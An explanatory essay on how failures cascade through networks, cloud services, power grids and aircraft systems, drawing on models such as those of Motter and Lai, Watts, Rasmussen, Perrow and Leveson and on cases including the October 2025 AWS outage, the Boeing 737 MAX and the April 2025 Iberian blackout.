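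The result depends on how unequal the loads are. In networks of about 5,000 nodes where a few nodes had very many links, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others when α was 0.2. Removing a random node did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even when α was 0.05. In Motter and Lai's test on a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

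This model suits internet traffic, and perhaps roads. It fits a power grid less well, because electricity divides among all the available paths instead of taking the shortest. It does correctly show that one failure on a grid can be followed by another some distance away. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) located successive outages on a real grid. In 60% of steps from one outage to the next, the second outage was on neither the same line nor a neighbouring one, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles. In the western US blackout of 10 August 1996, none of the first 18 outages was on a line next to the previous one.

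### Thresholds and networks that depend on each other

In the model from Watts (2002), *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, failures pass between neighbouring nodes. Each node has a threshold and fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a node with five neighbours fails after one of them does, while a node with twenty keeps working after three fail. Watts called a node "vulnerable" if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail (*Local cascades induced global contagion*). A small shock can spread far only if enough vulnerable nodes are linked to one another.

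Adding connections can therefore make large cascades more likely or less likely, depending on how many there already are. According to *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks*, large cascades occur only in random networks of intermediate density. A very sparse network is in separate pieces, and in a very dense one, a single failed neighbour is too small a share to tip another node. Watts meant the model to cover fads and the spread of innovations as well as infrastructure, and it seems best suited to people and firms that watch each other. It also fits a bank that fails when too many of its borrowers have failed, since a bank with many small loans is safer than one with a few large ones. It doesn't fit servers that share a load well, because their failures depend on the total load rather than the proportion of neighbours that have failed.

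Other systems depend on something outside their own network. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) studies power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power. Each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. A node works only while its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail, others lose that connection and fail too. Their computers then stop, which splits the computer network and cuts off more computers, and the stations that depend on those computers shut down.

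A random network whose nodes have four links each on average keeps a connected core until it loses 75% of its nodes. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when one of them loses about 39%. At that point, the working core drops abruptly from about 31% of the nodes to none. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that well-connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, stop being an advantage when networks depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

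The model resembles a power grid and its control system, or cloud services that call one another. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half the system. But the original model's networks are unusually fragile because no node has a second partner or a reserve. A real control centre may have batteries and a second power supply.

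*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) reports a milder version of the effect in simulated blackouts on a standard test grid. The grid appeared closer to the critical point, λ = 1, when the analysis included how line outages, lost load and isolated parts of the network affect one another. An estimate of λ that counts only one kind of failure can therefore be too low.

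### Overloads that outlast their cause

In the models of Motter and Lai and of Buldyrev and colleagues, a failed part stays failed. Computer systems can also stay down when every machine in them is working. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term *metastable failure* for an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

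Retries are the most common reason one failure sets off others. A program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again, which is sensible because most faults pass quickly. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) lists timeouts and retries among the ordinary tools that engineers use to make systems resilient. But when a server is slow because it is overloaded, each retry adds to its load.

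*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that handles 35 requests per time step, while clients send 30 new ones and repeat any request that has waited four steps. If demand jumps to 70 requests per step for three steps, 105 requests are left waiting. The newest will be answered in three steps, before any client retries, so once demand returns to 30 the queue shrinks by five per step and disappears in 21 steps. If the surge lasts five steps, 175 requests are left waiting and the newest will wait five steps, so clients send them again. Soon about 60 requests arrive per step, 30 new and 30 repeated, and the queue grows even though demand is back to normal. When the wait passes eight steps, clients send each request a third time.

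The server also spends much of its capacity on requests it has already answered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the overload is only a symptom of a cycle in which the steps each part takes to stabilize itself destabilize the other. Their simulated server would have recovered if it had handled original requests before retries. They also describe a gaming platform where a similar cycle made the number of active servers swing up and down, which an explanation based only on overload would leave out.

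Limiting retries reduces the danger but does not remove it. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a system always recovers once the trigger is gone if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the greatest possible amplification. If clients retry at most twice, each request can turn into three, so a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second is safe only below 333. With no limit on retries, there is no safe load. Above the safe load, the system is *vulnerable*, meaning it works normally until a large enough trigger occurs.

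Charapko (2024) gives the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Its safe limit is 500, though an engineer who saw a quarter of the capacity idle might conclude that the system was safe. If a spike causes enough retries to double the work, the system still faces 1,500 requests a second after the load returns to normal. To recover, operators have to push the load below 500, which means turning away a third of their usual customers for a time.

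Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though a few were only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade were metastable failures. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so the sample can't show how often an overload clears up without trouble.

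### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault in one database service in Northern Virginia set off a cascade that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes both a dependence between services and an overload that sustained itself.

The database, DynamoDB, runs behind a large and changing set of load balancers. Customers' programs find them through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. A program called the DNS Planner checked the condition of the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan listing which should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. They worked independently in separate locations so that the loss of one would not stop updates.

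Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan in use. One check was reasonable because an Enactor normally finished quickly. On this night, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The faster Enactor then began deleting plans much older than its own, which was a sensible way to clean up. At that moment, the slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, along with every address in it.

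At 11:48 p.m. the directory entry for DynamoDB was empty, and programs that looked it up could not connect. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so having three copies did not help. This first failure came from a *race condition*, a bug whose effect depends on the timing of two processes, rather than from a reasonable goal. AWS's engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entry at 2:25 a.m.

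The outage continued after the repair because the fault had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. An EC2 program called the DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. It doesn't place new virtual machines on a server without a lease, which makes sense because it no longer has a reliable record of what that server is doing. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region for more than two and a half hours. Existing virtual machines kept running, but customers could not start new ones.

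When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and the manager queued them again. Retrying is reasonable when a few leases have lapsed, but now it kept the queue too long for any attempt to finish in time. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after its trigger was gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

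That success passed the backlog on to the Network Manager, which sends each new virtual machine its network settings. The Network Manager had hours of delayed changes to work through, and by 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind. Customers could start virtual machines again, but some of the machines had no working network connection.

Another service, the Network Load Balancer, distributes traffic among customers' machines. Its health checks remove any machine that doesn't respond, which normally protects users from broken ones. The checks now failed on machines that were healthy but still waiting for their network settings. As the settings arrived, the results alternated between failure and success, so the system repeatedly removed and restored machines. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays caused automatic failovers that withdrew capacity from whole locations. Some applications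 were left with too few machines for their load, much like the ten servers at a load of 95. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back into service.

Other services failed in different ways. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned. It was designed to handle getting no response from the program that supplied account details, but this time the program returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but could not start new ones, which left some customers' systems unusable until early on 21 October.

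Most of the outage happened after the original fault was gone. The directory entry was empty for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but EC2 and the load balancers took until the afternoon to recover. The lease manager was designed to handle a few lapsed leases at a time, and the health checks were designed on the assumption that an unresponsive machine is usually broken. In each case, another subsystem's actions made the design assumption false.

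### Repair and human action

Engineers intervened at each major stage of the AWS outage, but branching-process models don't include repair, and Motter and Lai's model removes failed nodes permanently. Leaving out repair is reasonable for overloads that spread in seconds, but wrong for a cascade that lasts fourteen hours, where the outcome depends on how quickly people find each cause and whether their remedy works. Huang and colleagues partly account for repair, since in their model a trigger does more harm the longer it lasts, so it matters whether engineers remove it before too many retries build up.

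*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 reports of software incidents that involved automation and found that people had to step in to resolve 75% of them. The share among all such incidents is probably lower, because automatic repairs that work at once are rarely reported. People can also spread a failure when they step in, as the staff at Knight did.

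Systems also change between cascades. Ren and Dobson note that power engineers work hard to prevent the cascades they consider likely, so those that still happen often involve rare events or interactions that nobody anticipated. In the 14 years of data that Dobson and colleagues used, 84% of cascades stopped at the first generation, which they attribute to careful design and operation. A spread factor measured on such a grid already reflects the work of the people who run it, so it would be too low for a similar system without them, or for one in which failures spread faster than they can act.

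## How optimisation uses up safety margins

An operator could raise the load on a group of ten servers from 75 to 95 in ten small steps, and customers would notice no difference after any step. This is an example of *drift*, in which a series of locally sensible improvements brings a system close to failure without anyone choosing that outcome. The improvements use up the *safety margin*, the distance between normal operation and the point at which the system fails. If seven changes each use up a tenth of the remaining margin, less than half of the original margin is left, though no reviewer approved losing more than a tenth.

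### Three limits

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three limits: bankruptcy, more work than staff will accept, and unsafe work. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers also push the work towards efficiency and away from bankruptcy, while staff push it towards less effort and away from overwork, and both pressures move it towards the safety limit.

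People can usually see the limits on cost and workload coming, because costs appear in every budget and staff feel their workload every day. The safety limit is much harder to see, mainly because hazardous systems have several defences. If a crew skips one of two checks, the other still catches any error, and the only visible result is the time saved. But the shortcut is unsafe if someone in another department has dropped the other check, and the crew may have no way of knowing. Rasmussen concluded that overlapping defences tend to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. This resembles Goodhart's law, since a firm that optimises the costs it can measure may give up a safety margin it can't measure.

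One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The ferry was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and it took too many passengers. The docking procedure had also changed, because managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different from the one at Calais, and put the crew under time pressure. Separate departments and companies made these decisions, each trying to be cost-effective, and none could see their combined effect. Rasmussen thought that by then quite ordinary variation in someone's behaviour was enough to set off the accident, and that if one trigger had been absent, another would very likely have occurred.

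### Tuning a forest for the expected fires

Unlike Rasmussen's model, two other lines of research use equations, and they give different reasons why optimised systems can fail so badly. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) describes systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to withstand expected shocks, but that are extremely sensitive to other shocks and to small design flaws.

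Carlson and Doyle's example is a forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards. If the trees grow at random, the yield rises with their density only until about 59% of cells are full. Beyond that critical point, a connected mass of trees spans the forest and one spark can destroy much of it. A forester who chooses where to leave gaps can get a much higher yield. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, placing each where it would most increase the expected yield, and reached yields above 90%. The gaps formed firebreaks, which enclosed small clusters of trees where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare.

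To put numbers on the trade-off, suppose a simpler forest has a dry half and a wet half of 100 hectares each, and nine in ten fires start in the dry half. The forester can divide the forest into at most twelve blocks, with blocks of equal size within each half. Each fire burns one block.

| Blocks in dry half | Blocks in wet half | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the dry half | Average loss if 90% start in the wet half |
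|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 16.7 ha | 16.7 ha |
| 7 | 5 | 14.9 ha | 19.4 ha |
| 8 | 4 | 13.8 ha | 23.8 ha |
| 9 | 3 | 13.3 ha | 31.1 ha |

The best plan for the expected fires has nine blocks in the dry half and three in the wet half. It saves 3.3 hectares per fire compared with even spacing, but loses 14.4 hectares more if the climate changes and most fires start in the wet half. The last step of the optimisation, from eight and four to nine and three, has the worst trade-off. It saves about 0.4 hectares per fire in the expected conditions and loses about 7.4 more if most fires start in the wet half. A forester who judges plans by past fires would still take that step, because only the saving is visible in those fires.

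The tuned forest is also sensitive to mistakes. If one firebreak in the wet half has a gap, a fire there can burn 67 hectares instead of 33. In Carlson and Doyle's grid, a single tree in the wrong cell can let a fire through, while a random forest hardly changes if a tree moves. They mention the Ariane 5 crash as an example of this sensitivity in systems that rely on software. They also note that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to gain robustness, and judging by the table, the loss of yield can be small. Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system. It also assumes a single designer who knows where sparks usually land, whereas Rasmussen's ferry had no single designer and nobody with comparable knowledge of where accidents would start.

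### Power grids near a critical point

No single designer optimises a power grid. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) argues that grids approach a critical point through two ordinary, opposing processes. Demand grows, and sending more power through existing lines is cheaper than building new ones. In Fairley's summary of the idea (*Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids*, 2013), economic forces can lead operators to accept higher and higher power levels. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, and demand then starts to use up the new margin.

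Together, these processes can keep the grid near a critical load. *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (2002) used three models to study such a load, at which the average size of blackouts rises sharply. When the load is well below this point, large blackouts are rare, so there is little reason to invest and the load gradually rises. Above it, blackouts are so frequent that engineers add capacity faster than demand grows. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004) simulated these dynamics in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, including growing demand, repairs after failures and new generators. The grid can approach its limit without anyone intending it, because it is reasonable to upgrade after a blackout and then to use the added capacity.

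The main data are records of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) report in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* that the sizes in such records have a power-law tail, meaning that blackouts become rarer only slowly as size increases. The blackout of August 1996 in north-western America cut off 30,390 megawatts, and that of August 2003 in the north-east cut off 61,800, according to Dobson and Carreras. If the chance of exceeding a given size were inversely proportional to that size, one in 62 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts would be at least as large as the one in 2003. If the chance instead fell exponentially, and blackouts above 1,000 megawatts exceeded that level by 1,000 on average, the share would be about one in 10²⁶.

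The data show that very large blackouts are a rare but normal part of how the grid behaves, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Carlson and Doyle's forest model also produces a power law, even when the sparks follow something close to a bell curve, and they warn against treating power laws alone as a sign of a critical point. *Re-inventing Willis* objects to their own explanation because a generalised version of their model produces a power law only by assuming three other power laws. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* describes a clearer difference between the two accounts in its 2011 comparison, where a self-organised forest looks much the same everywhere while an optimised one has firebreaks concentrated in particular places. Blackout sizes alone can't show which kind of system produced them. The spread factor is more direct evidence, and on one real grid it stayed clearly below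 the critical value of 1 even late in long cascades.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives a detailed history of the software. The report, which followed an 18-month investigation, is highly critical of Boeing but draws heavily on the company's own e-mails and documents.

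MCAS originally had a modest purpose. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to be mounted further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. In a tight high-speed turn that regulators require as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. It acted only when the speed, the G-force and the *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were all high, which hardly ever happens on airline flights.

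In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX also handled poorly there when close to a stall. The software already solved a similar problem, so using it was an obvious choice. A tail surface has less effect at low speed, so the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes Indonesia's accident investigators as saying that this was much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

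Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. These sensors stick out near the nose, and the committee cites at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. When another engineer raised the risk of faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "Major". According to AirInsight's account of the Indonesian findings, that category did not require more rigorous analysis.

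MCAS could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that it was working against his adjustments. One engineer wrote that this was not a safety matter, except that a pilot who fought the software could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. Participants in a meeting that month saw no need to redesign MCAS to deal with false readings. Boeing later told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that its engineers and pilots had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations without a correction could make the control column too heavy to move.

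Safety then depended on the pilots, who Boeing assumed would treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot took about four seconds to respond, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents recorded this between 2015 and 2018, and Boeing could find no record of sharing them with the FAA. On the day Boeing's leadership approved the low-speed version, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the flight manual on the grounds that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

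| Design decision | Assumption it broke or relied on wrongly | Check that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extension to low speeds | MCAS acts only in extreme manoeuvres | Boeing did not update the certification plans to cover low speeds |
| Limit raised from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | A false activation moves the tail only a little | The original safety assessment covered only the smaller movement |
| Reliance on one sensor | A false reading is harmless or shuts MCAS down | No simulator test included all the other alarms that a false reading sets off |
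| Repeated activation | A pilot who can handle one activation can handle several | Boeing's formal certification records did not document the reasoning |
| Removal from the manual | Pilots recognise the fault within four seconds | The FAA never considered the ten-second result |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of regulators, reports that the certification plans were not updated. The panel also found that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). The lack of an integrated evaluation matters because each decision made the others riskier. Relying on a single sensor is less risky if the software can move the tail only 0.6 degrees, and repeated activation is less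 risky if pilots know the software exists.

A replacement sensor on Lion Air's aircraft had a 21-degree error that nobody detected, according to SINTEF (2020). On the flight before the crash, a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next morning, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. On the Ethiopian flight, it activated four times.

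### Drift or negligence

After an accident, anyone can pick out the changes that led towards it and ignore those that made no difference or added safety. Rasmussen's examples include Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These were all disasters, so they can't show whether organisations without disasters drifted any less. For the idea of drift to be more than hindsight, it has to yield predictions that could turn out false.

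If Rasmussen is right, records of routine changes at firms under cost pressure should show more reductions in safety margins than increases, even at firms that have had no accident. Random mistakes would produce both reductions and increases. Overlapping defences should also decay faster than defences whose loss people notice at once. People should use some of any new margin to improve performance, as Rasmussen thought they did with radar on ships and anti-lock brakes in cars. Testing the first prediction would require a sample of changes chosen without knowing which firms later had accidents, which accident reports can't provide.

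Rasmussen also expected that removing one trigger would leave a system open to another, and the second 737 MAX crash is evidence for this. The Indonesian investigators blamed Boeing's design, but also Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the Florida firm that supplied the sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* mentions that the Lion Air captain had shown poor technique in a stall assessment in 2015. But the Ethiopian aircraft, which had a different airline and crew and no known technical problems, crashed in much the same way. Lion Air's failings therefore can't be the main explanation. A negligent design would also have failed at both airlines, though, so the second crash does not distinguish drift from negligence.

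In 2002, Carreras and colleagues reported that blackout sizes had a power-law tail, which implied that very large blackouts would keep happening. A year later came the blackout of August 2003, which would have been practically impossible if the tail were exponential. Fairley judged in 2013 that the group's explanation had held up. One blackout is weak evidence for their account of growing demand and repairs, but it is evidence against the view that such events are too rare to plan for.

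The House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the regulator. Concealment competes with drift as an explanation, because people who hide a risk must have some idea that it exists, while commercial pressure is one of the forces in Rasmussen's model of drift. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing had also built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control stick.

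Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about MCAS, including its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had been deceptive or had shown poor judgement. Some of the committee's evidence fits the drift explanation well. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot who took ten seconds to react had been unable to counter it. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

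Drift is a good explanation of how software designed to move the tail 0.6 degrees came to move it 2.5 without anyone reassessing the whole system. But the engineers who had asked in writing what a faulty sensor would do could see the safety limit, and Boeing could have answered them with a simulator test. Its failure to run one with all the alarms sounding looks more like negligence than drift.

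## Failures in which every part works as designed

On both 737 MAX flights, MCAS followed its specification, but only after a sensor had given a false reading. Some accidents happen without any faulty part. In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Nobody has recovered the craft, but investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from sensors in its legs. The sensors were meant to detect touchdown, but they could also register the jolt when the legs unfolded high above the ground. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software probably stored the signal, checked it about 40 metres above the ground, and switched off the engines because the signal indicated that the lander had touched down.

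If so, the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, and more reliable versions of them would not have prevented the crash. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the safety of the whole system depends on how its parts affect one another. Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson both built theories on this idea, but they disagree about how preventable such accidents are.

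### Perrow's argument

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light in the control room suggested the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do.

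Perrow's argument starts from *complex interactions*, which arise in systems where one part serves several others, feedback runs between distant parts, and operators know the state of the process only through instruments. Small failures in these systems can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't at first understand. Testing can't catch all of these combinations, because their number grows much faster than the number of parts. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three.

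He then adds *tight coupling*, in which parts are connected so quickly and directly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. A tightly coupled process can't easily pause, its steps have to follow a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those its designers provided. A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week.

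Perrow concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have some accidents whatever its operators do. Complexity lets parts interact in ways the operators don't expect, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. In his view, better management can't fully solve this, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Staff deal with surprises best when they are free to improvise, but in a tightly coupled process the effects of a wrong improvisation spread at once, so staff need to follow central procedures exactly. Extra safety devices aren't an easy solution either, since each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

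| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Nuclear power plants | Universities |
| Mostly simple, expected sequences | Dams | Most manufacturing |

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come with the system, though he thought they were rare. His premises give good reason to think that the chance of one isn't zero, but they don't show how large it is, and his recommendation to abandon nuclear power altogether depends on that too. If a plant has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, it has about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance over 50 years is about 0.5%. No operator can rule out the accident at either rate, but the argument for closing the plant is much stronger at the higher one.

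Perrow's accidents also begin with failures, usually several small ones such as the stuck valve. Leveson dropped that requirement.

### Leveson's account

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is anyone or anything that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits, such as a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Every controller relies on a model of the process, which may be a few variables in a program or a picture in someone's head. An accident happens when control doesn't keep the process within those limits, often because the model no longer matches the process. The lander's software, for example, had the wrong value for the variable that recorded whether the craft had touched down.

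Leveson lists four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to take an action that safety requires, such as opening a train's doors during a fire, or take one that creates a hazard, such as opening them between stations. It may take a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as opening the doors just before the train stops. Or it may stop an action too soon or continue it too long, such as when it stops closing the doors while there is still a gap. A program that runs the doors could do all four while working as designed if its designers had given it no information about fires, speed or gaps.

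This account gives more reason for hope than Perrow's. If accidents come from missing limits, engineers can look for those limits beforehand by checking when each action of each controller would be dangerous. But almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight, so a neat description of a past disaster is little evidence for the theory. A better test is whether engineers using the method find hazards that other methods miss, before anyone is hurt. The method also requires somebody who can see the whole system, which is difficult in a national power grid with thousands of owners.

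### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that was too high.

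Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Voltage rises when the grid produces more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules then required. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it halves its output because the market price has dropped, it absorbs only 10, and voltage rises. If the plant disconnects, it absorbs nothing. The rule is simple and predictable, and works as long as something else on the grid responds to the voltage.

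In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes, which began at 12:03 and 12:19. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports from Spain and reconnecting lines inside the country, and the swings died away. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its normal range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage had been low during the swings. By 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the rest could be switched on only by hand.

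Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, some smaller ones cut theirs or disconnected, and voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped to protect itself, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 more across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later they lost their last link to France.

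Disconnecting is a sensible rule for a single plant, since high voltage can destroy its equipment. Whether it is safe for the grid depends on how close together the plants' limits are. Suppose ten plants have limits 1 kilovolt apart, from 436 to 445 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 436, one plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 437.5. A second follows, then two together, then three, then the last three. If the limits were 2 kilovolts apart, the first loss would still raise the voltage to 437.5, but the next limit would be 438, so the other nine plants would keep running. Each plant follows the same kind of rule in both cases, but the spread factor is above 1 with the closer limits and zero with the wider ones.

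On the real grid, a voltage that was acceptable to the operator could be at or near the limit of what a power plant had to tolerate before disconnecting. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435 at times, but its generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on when they began operating.

The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation. It worked as designed in both countries. Its designers had planned for low frequency, the usual sign of a shortage, and they had reason to expect shortages because earlier European blackouts had unfolded that way. But the scheme could not lower the voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it by lightening the load on the lines. The panel recommended that operators update their defence plans to cover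 fast changes in voltage.

All four of Leveson's kinds of unsafe control action appear in this sequence. Several of them broke no rule.

| Unsafe control action | Example on 28 April | Did it follow the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Required action missing | Renewable plants did not absorb more reactive power as voltage rose | Yes, the rules called for a fixed ratio |
| Hazardous action taken | Plants disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power | In part, since some had limits set lower than the rules allowed |
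| Wrong timing | Some plants tripped instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass | Not always |
| Stopped too soon | Reactors that operators had disconnected during the swings stayed off | Manual switching was normal practice |

Some parts of the Iberian grid did not work as designed. Many protection settings diverged from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Several large conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control voltage, met their target for reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules set no penalty for missing the target and no standard for how quickly a station should respond. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More heavy rotating generators, which some people had suggested, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's, according to the passages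 of the final report in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

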